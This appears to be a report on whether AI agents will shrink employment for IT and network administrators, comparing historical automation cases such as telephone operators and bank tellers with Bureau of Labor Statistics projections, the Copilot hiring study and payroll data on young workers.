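In a hypothetical case, if a radiologist spends half her day reading scans and software halves the time that takes, she saves a quarter of her day. A hospital would then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by a third. It would need fewer if software read most scans alone and the law stopped requiring a radiologist's signature. It is too early to know how automation will affect the number of radiologists. Bank tellers also seemed to have withstood automation for some years before their numbers fell.

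### What made the difference

These cases fit a pattern that Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) describe. A technology that automates nearly all of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did, sharply reduces demand for workers, while one that automates only a few tasks reduces demand less and may even increase it.

| Occupation | What machines or customers took over | What happened to demand | Jobs | Pay |
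|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Connecting calls, almost the whole job | The network grew, but new calls no longer needed operators | Almost all gone | Lower for those who had to change occupation |
| Bank tellers | Handling cash, then much of the rest | Banks opened more branches, then closed them | Up, then down nearly 30% | Below average |
| Travel agents | Searching and booking | Customers still wanted help with complicated trips | Down more than 60% | Up relative to others |
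| Accounting clerks | Mostly simple tasks | Probably limited | Down 32% | Up 39% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert tasks | Enough for nearly three times as many workers | Up 175% | Down 13% |
| Radiologists | Part of reading scans | Still strong | Still in demand | Still high |

Demand explains much of what happened to the number of jobs, but growing demand protects workers only while the service still needs them. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, and banks opened enough new branches to offset the teller jobs lost to the machines, until customers stopped needing branches. People also made far more telephone calls after dial service arrived, but this didn't protect operators' jobs because machines had taken over their last task in a local call.

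Changes in pay depend on the kind of task that machines take over. Travel agents and accounting clerks lost simple work, and average pay rose in both occupations while many people lost their jobs. Inventory clerks lost harder work, and their average pay fell while the number of jobs grew. So even when the remaining tasks in a job become more valuable, fewer people may be employed to do them.

### Which case IT administration resembles

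IT administration looks most like accounting so far. Companies use both to support their other work, so they don't buy much more of either when the price falls. Scripts and cloud services had already removed many of an administrator's simple tasks before AI agents arrived, as accounting software did for clerks. The remaining work, such as diagnosing unfamiliar faults and planning network security, takes expertise. If this continues, we would expect fewer administrators with better pay.

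AI agents could break the pattern because they also do some of the expert work. The best agents already repair more than half of a set of difficult server faults. If an agent diagnoses the fault and a person only fits the replacement disk, the administrator's job starts to resemble an inventory clerk's, and pay falls. Inventory clerks gained jobs because demand for their work grew, but demand for IT administration probably won't grow nearly as much, so administrators could lose both pay and jobs.

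First-line IT support is closer to the work of telephone operators. Someone who spends most of the day resetting passwords and answering common questions has a narrow set of tasks that are much the same in every company. Users can do some of this work themselves, just as callers learned to dial. The resemblance isn't perfect, because support workers also deal with people who can't describe what is wrong.

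The history of bank tellers suggests that system administrators might have more to fear from losing the need for local servers than from AI doing part of their job. Cash machines did part of the teller's job but left the branch in place, while mobile banking reduced the need for the branch itself. Similarly, if a company stops running its own servers and rents everything as a finished service, much of the local work disappears, including the difficult part that no AI agent could do.

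Someone else in the company may also take over a worker's tasks with better tools. During the 1980s, graphic designers began using publishing software to set pages they had previously sent to typesetters. Employment rose for designers and fell for typesetters. Bessen found that this pattern was common in data from 1980 to 2013. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7 percent a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers more. After allowing for both effects, he found a gain of only about 0.45 percent a year. A software developer with a good AI agent could take over an administrator's work in the same way, and the move towards DevOps has already started this shift.

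The US had 323,600 network and systems administrators in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 4.1 percent fewer by 2035. The table shows how many would remain after ten years if their jobs disappeared as quickly as those in the earlier cases.

| If administrators followed | Fall in the earlier case | Administrators left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The official projection | None used | 310,400 |
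| Accounting clerks | 32% in 38 years | About 290,000 |
| Bank tellers since 2010 | Nearly 30% in about 15 years | About 255,000 |
| Travel agents | 60% in about 25 years | About 225,000 |
| Young telephone operators | 50–80% almost at once | 65,000 to 162,000 |

In the first four rows, employers could make many of the cuts by not replacing people who leave. Most current administrators would keep their jobs, but trainees would find it much harder to get a first one. In the last row, mid-career workers would have to find other work at the same time as many of their colleagues. Operators over 25 were the most likely to stop working altogether, presumably because they had more to lose and less time to start again.

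### Whether past machines are a guide to AI

Earlier cases are probably a good guide to how slowly employers reorganise. AT&T took decades to replace its operators with a machine that already existed, because so much of its business depended on the operators. A company whose payroll runs on a fifteen-year-old server has similar problems on a smaller scale. Customers can also delay a technology that works, as they did with the automatic elevator, though most employees don't care who resets their password as long as it happens quickly.

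We can learn less from the earlier cases about how much of a job AI can eventually do. Cash machines could never learn to handle mortgage complaints, so tellers could move to work the machines couldn't do. An AI agent that restores backups today may plan network security after its next update. Bessen wrote in 2016 that new AI might fully automate jobs in the future, although he expected this to happen in only a few occupations soon. His single case among 271 comes from sixty years of machines that could each do a limited range of things, so it doesn't mean there is a one-in-271 chance that AI will eliminate an occupation.

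Feigenbaum and Gross think the telephone case was harsher than what most workers face now. Mechanical switching did little except replace labour, whereas AI helps some workers and replaces others. They also think few uses of AI will affect a single occupation as large as telephone operation was, and that local operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today will. Since they wrote this, AI agents have become much better at doing whole tasks without help, which makes AI more like mechanical switching than it was. Job losses could also be more abrupt than they expected, because a software provider can sell the same agent to every city at once, while AT&T had to install equipment exchange by exchange.

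The most worrying difference from the switch to dial service is how many occupations AI can affect at once. Dial service removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a city, so they could still look for work in the other 98 percent. Typing and secretarial work paid about as well as telephone work and used similar skills. An administrator who loses her job to an AI agent would naturally look at programming, customer service or office management, but AI is taking over tasks in all of these. In the telephone study, the recovery for young women entering the labour market was weaker where demand for labour was already low. If AI weakens demand across most office work at once, the good outcome for later generations of young women may be hard to repeat. Former office workers might then have to look for jobs in fields such as nursing or the skilled trades, which take years of training to enter.

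## What has happened to IT employment since 2022

So far, nothing in IT resembles the switch to dial service. The number of network and systems administrators in the US fell 4.8 percent, from 339,900 in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 323,600 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of computer programmers fell by a quarter, while the number of software developers grew.

### The official counts

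The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 counts with its newest ones. The last column shows what the bureau expects by 2035.

| Occupation | 2022 | 2025 | Change | Expected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,594,500 | 1,717,800 | +7.7% | +10.2% |
| Network architects | 180,200 | 181,800 | +0.9% | +7.7% |
| Network and systems administrators | 339,900 | 323,600 | −4.8% | −4.1% |
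| Software testers | 200,800 | 187,600 | −6.6% | +5.7% |
| Web developers | 98,800 | 87,400 | −11.5% | +3.8% |
| Computer programmers | 147,400 | 110,800 | −24.8% | −7.3% |

Programmers mostly write code, while developers also design the software and have a much wider range of duties (Fortune, 2025). Programmers lost 36,600 jobs, while developers gained 123,300. Some programmers may only have changed their job title, as some administrators did when they became DevOps engineers.

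The number of network support specialists also fell 14 percent, from 177,900 in 2022 to 152,700 in 2024, although the official forecast in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* is for 2 percent growth by 2034.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't mention AI agents in its explanation for the decline in administrators. In its previous forecast, it expected their number to fall 4 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 331,500, and attributed this to DevOps, outsourced network management and administrators' own automation of routine tasks. The bureau thinks AI may increase demand for developers, since someone has to build and maintain the AI systems.

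The outlook for electricians is better than for administrators. According to official figures repeated in Trade Colleges' *Electrician Career Guide 2026* (2026), the US had about 818,700 electricians in 2024 and will have 9 percent more by 2034. The guide gives about 81,000 openings a year, or one for every ten electricians. Administrators can expect about 14,300 a year, or one for every 23 administrators, all to replace people who leave the occupation. But electricians earn less, with median pay of $62,350 in 2024 compared with $96,800 for administrators.

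In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3 percent between 2025 and 2035, and construction and extraction occupations, which include plumbers, to grow by 5.1 percent. The bureau's projections fit the claim that IT goes first if we compare IT administrators with electricians, but not if we compare all computer work with construction.

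### How much the projections are worth

The bureau has a poor record of forecasting employment in this occupation. In 2016 there were 391,300 administrators, and the bureau forecast 6 percent growth by 2026, as reposted in CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Network and Computer Systems Administrators*. By 2025 their number had fallen by 17 percent. In 2022 the bureau again forecast growth, this time of 2.5 percent by 2032, but it has since changed that to a decline.

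The Bureau of Labor Statistics' other IT forecasts have also got worse. It expected 130,800 programmers in 2032, but there were only 121,200 in 2024, according to its *Computer Programmers*. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) reports that it forecast ten-year growth in developer jobs of 25.7 percent from 2022 and 15.8 percent from 2024. Its latest forecast is 10.2 percent.

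The new forecast for administrators also looks optimistic. It implies a loss of about 1,300 jobs a year, compared with about 5,400 a year between 2022 and 2025. At the 2022–2025 rate, the occupation would shrink to its projected 2035 size in about two and a half years.

These projections can't be used to judge whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because the bureau assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. It also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence of a lasting change.

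In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began sorting occupations into four categories of relative AI exposure. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the theoretical scores behind them assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### A natural experiment in contract dates

Job counts don't show whether AI caused any of these changes. The best evidence on that question is about GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it while a programmer works. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies Copilot's effect on hiring at 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 percent of American programmers.

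Comparing firms that bought Copilot early with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the early buyers were already hiring more people before Copilot existed. If they kept hiring more afterwards, Copilot would appear to create jobs.

The two economists got around this by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already used GitHub to store and manage code, and each reviewed its GitHub contract on a regular schedule. At a large company, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before it can be installed. They already meet for the contract review, so buying Copilot then takes much less effort than arranging a separate purchase. GitHub and its customers had set the schedules before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023, so a firm's review date should be unrelated to its hiring plans.

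A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical staff a month. The review changed the adoption decision at only about a fifth of firms, so its effect on hiring at those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people to 39.

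Separations did not rise, so the firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Technical headcount did not measurably change during the first year, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is only about 0.2 percent of the average firm's 8,000 employees.

Some checks support the estimate. Contract reviews did not affect technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, and afterwards they did not affect the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. General cost-cutting at review time would probably have reduced both. Firms also advertised fewer jobs, but the remaining advertisements stayed open no longer than before, so the firms apparently wanted fewer people and weren't just having trouble finding them.

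Most of the reduction was among junior software engineers. Firms that adopted Copilot because of the review hired roughly 40 percent fewer of them, but hiring did not change for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers, the closest group in the study to IT administrators. Adoption also reduced the share of junior technical hires going into jobs with a lot of coding from 72 percent to an estimated 52 percent.

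This is surprising at first, because beginners usually gain the most speed from AI in experiments. But AI also makes senior engineers faster at the simple coding that beginners would have done, so an employer may leave that work with a senior engineer, who also knows how the system fits together.

Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. New hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Firms hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside but filled as many of these posts internally as before. Knowing a company's own systems seems to have become more valuable, which should help an administrator who has spent nine years with the same servers.

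Hiring at these firms does not support Blinder's fear about work moving abroad. They did not shift hiring towards India, where the slowdown may have been slightly steeper than at headquarters. Work that a company can specify well enough to send abroad may also be the easiest to give to AI.

The result for systems and infrastructure engineers is only partly reassuring, because Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window during the study, so it was little help in diagnosing a failed server. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor launched the business versions of their coding tools. Today's agents can run commands on a server and repair many faults, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with them.

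The firms in the study are also large multinationals, and the 29 percent figure applies only to those that adopted Copilot because of their review date. Graduates turned away by these firms may find work at smaller companies. Alternatively, firms that use Copilot may take business from competitors, whose job losses the study would miss. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and has a commercial interest in the subject, although its records also made the study possible.

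### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They grouped occupations by the theoretical exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and compared workers of the same age.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, employment of people the same age grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the others, but there were only 89. The shortfall is

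$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percent. News reports could easily turn this into a claim that AI has destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs, but almost half of the gap is growth in other occupations.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. As in the Copilot study, it comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving or losing their jobs. Pay hardly changed. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

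Experienced workers show no comparable gap. This may be partly because nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 with a job was hired recently, and everyone leaves that age group within four years. If employers hired 30 percent fewer people of every age, the number of young employees would therefore fall quickly, while the number of 45-year-old employees would barely change for some time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Raymond and Dillon measured hiring directly and found a decline for junior software engineers but not for experienced ones.

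The pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology companies, so it isn't specific to IT. That makes a broader cause than a few bad years for software more likely. It also means the 19 percent doesn't measure how young IT administrators are doing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The ADP customers in the sample are larger than typical American companies, and the study excludes companies that opened or closed during the period it covers.

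They also found a smaller gap when they allowed for the education each occupation requires. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so anything that made life harder for graduates after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. But allowing for education might also hide a real effect, because if AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, it would affect graduates first.

### Explanations other than AI

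The decline in administrators began long before ChatGPT. Their number fell from 391,300 in 2016 to 366,400 in 2018 (according to a college catalogue on SmartCatalogIQ) and 339,900 in 2022, an average fall of 2.3 percent a year. From 2022 to 2025 it fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year. The government changed its occupational classification between 2016 and 2022, so some of the earlier fall may only reflect a change in who counts as an administrator. Even so, the earlier decline was at least as fast, which makes it harder to attribute the later one to AI.

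The most recent year looks worse. The number of administrators fell by 2.4 percent between 2024 and 2025. A separate official survey, which leaves out the self-employed, shows a similar fall of 2.3 percent, from 321,580 in 2024, according to Comparitech, to 314,340 in May 2025, according to the careers site Assessment.com. One year isn't enough to establish a trend, and AI agents were still new to most companies in May 2025.

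Programmers lost jobs at least as fast after the dot-com boom ended as they have since 2022. No AI system could write a useful program then. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a government data series, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 492,000 in 2003, a fall of 29 percent. This series is based on what households report and gives much higher counts than the table above, so the two can't be joined.

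Besides AI, the usual explanation for the recent losses is higher interest rates. Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, when borrowing was cheap, to build products that might pay off years later. After rates rose in 2022, those products and the jobs of the people building them became harder to justify. ChatGPT came out that November, so the trend in software jobs fits either explanation.

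Raymond and Dillon's data give this explanation considerable support. At firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, the average monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Few firms had adopted another company's AI coding assistant by then. Raymond and Dillon estimate that broader conditions in technical occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

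That estimate challenges the payroll study, because comparing exposed occupations with others can make a slump in software look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is hard to explain as the end of a temporary hiring boom.

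They also have doubts about comparing firms, because a company waiting for its contract review may already be hiring fewer juniors if its managers expect to buy AI tools soon. If so, the difference between firms would understate the effect of AI. Both studies show employers hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI without dismissing more staff. Because their methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is better evidence than either study alone, but AI probably doesn't explain the whole payroll gap.

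### Why total employment shows so little

Studies of total employment mostly find no large effect of AI. In the ADP records, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment overall grew by about 6 percent. The Chicago Fed found that the occupations where AI is most applicable gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024, but this is a weak test because ChatGPT did not exist for most of those years. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

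Computer jobs as a whole are still increasing. The US gained 41,060 of them between May 2024 and May 2025, according to official data cited in *More H-1Bs than There Are Computer Jobs* (Miano, 2026), an article from a group that campaigns for less immigration. The country has about five million computer jobs, so the number grew by roughly 0.8 percent, the same rate as all employment that year.

Some exposed occupations outside IT did worse. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the same year. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald. First-line IT support is similar work, so for help-desk technicians this figure is more relevant than the average for computer jobs.

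AI may have affected the number of jobs even though studies have not detected an effect. Meng and Chen find that the studies' estimates are too imprecise to rule out even the extreme case, in which all the working time people report saving with AI has turned into lost jobs.

The reason is that the savings are still small as a share of all work. Suppose 40 percent of the people in an occupation use AI and each saves 5 percent of their time. AI then frees

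$$0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02$$

or 2 percent of the occupation's labour. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would be 2 percent lower than otherwise. A study with a margin of error of 3 percentage points couldn't distinguish that from no effect, and would report that it had found nothing significant.

These numbers are invented, but they are close to the gap in the payroll records, where the most exposed occupations grew 2 points less than the average. That gap could mean employers converted every saved hour into fewer jobs, or it could be ordinary variation between industries. The data are also too imprecise to rule out that AI created some jobs. So the null results are good evidence against a collapse in employment, but we can't tell much from them about how employers use the time AI saves. That will be easier to measure if the savings grow to 20 or 30 percent.

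### Vacancies and layoffs

Vacancies have fallen much more than jobs. Comparitech counted 7,354 vacancies for network administrators in 2022 and 5,552 in 2025, a drop of 24.5 percent, while the number of administrators fell by less than 5 percent. A count from a single website is weak evidence, but this pattern is what we would expect if employers were not replacing people who left.

Across the wider IT market, employers still had nearly half a million open postings in May 2025, including 208,791 that were new that month, according to figures from the trade association CompTIA reported by CIO Dive. Demand was still strong for software developers, systems engineers and security specialists.

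A year later, Goldman Sachs economists found that openings in occupations where AI can substitute for people had fallen below their level before the pandemic, according to the Daily Herald. Openings in other occupations had fallen too, but more gradually. This is consistent with AI further reducing openings in a generally weaker job market.

Job postings have become harder to interpret because AI makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers who write postings with AI may advertise more jobs that they are less serious about filling. Half a million postings may therefore mean fewer hires than the same number did in 2019.

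The number of IT workers laid off because of AI is harder to find. The government's monthly layoff figures are grouped by industry, not occupation, so an IT administrator laid off by a hospital is counted under health care. Company announcements are not much better, because a manager who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for the layoffs.

The data on separations in the two large studies are more reliable, and neither study attributes much of the change to separations. But separations include both layoffs and resignations. Workers who are nervous about finding another job quit less often, so the Copilot study could show no change in separations even if companies had laid off more people.

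Pay doesn't suggest a collapse in demand for administrators either. Their median salary rose 2.4 percent, about the rate of inflation, from $96,800 in May 2024 to $99,130 in May 2025. If AI were already removing simple tasks and leaving expert ones, as accounting software did for accounting clerks, we might expect a larger increase. If it were removing the expert tasks, pay should have started to fall.

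### Fewer hires, fewer jobs and the end of an occupation

A fall in hiring can take many years to cause a large fall in jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, 10 percent of them leave each year, and it normally hires 100 people to replace them. If it cuts hiring by 29 percent, to 71 people a year, it still has 971 staff at the end of the first year. As the staff shrinks, fewer people leave each year, and the total levels off at 710, where departures match the 71 hires.

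In general, if a share $s$ of the staff leaves each year and the company hires $H$ people, the number of staff after $t$ years is

$$N_t = \frac{H}{s} + \left(N_0 - \frac{H}{s}\right)(1-s)^t$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. The table shows the results for three cuts in hiring, with no layoffs in any of them.

| Cut in hiring | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
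|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 971 | 881 | 811 | 710 |
| 40% | 960 | 836 | 739 | 600 |
| 100% | 900 | 590 | 349 | 0 |

Even a 40 percent cut in hiring removes only 4 percent of the jobs in the first year. This is why Raymond and Dillon could find a large effect on hiring and none on headcount. Stable headcounts in 2026 therefore don't show that an occupation is safe, because an earlier cut in hiring may not have affected them yet.

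The last row shows how long an occupation can last without new hires. A company that stopped hiring technicians would still employ about a third of its current ones after ten years. To eliminate IT administration within a decade, employers would have to dismiss many administrators as well as stop hiring new ones. At present they do neither, and the official figures still include about 13,400 openings a year.

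A fall in hiring alone mostly hurts graduates looking for a first job. Once layoffs begin, mid-career administrators are at risk too, as the older telephone operators were.

A long shortage of junior jobs would also worsen the problem Bainbridge described, because fewer people would learn the work. Companies that still need experienced administrators in 2036 might have to pay them more, unless agents can do the expert work by then.

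If agents begin to replace established administrators, job separations should rise and employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs should fall behind. Neither was visible in the Copilot data up to June 2025, and experienced workers had not fallen behind in the payroll records by June 2026. The agents that did best on the server-repair tests came out after both sets of data end.
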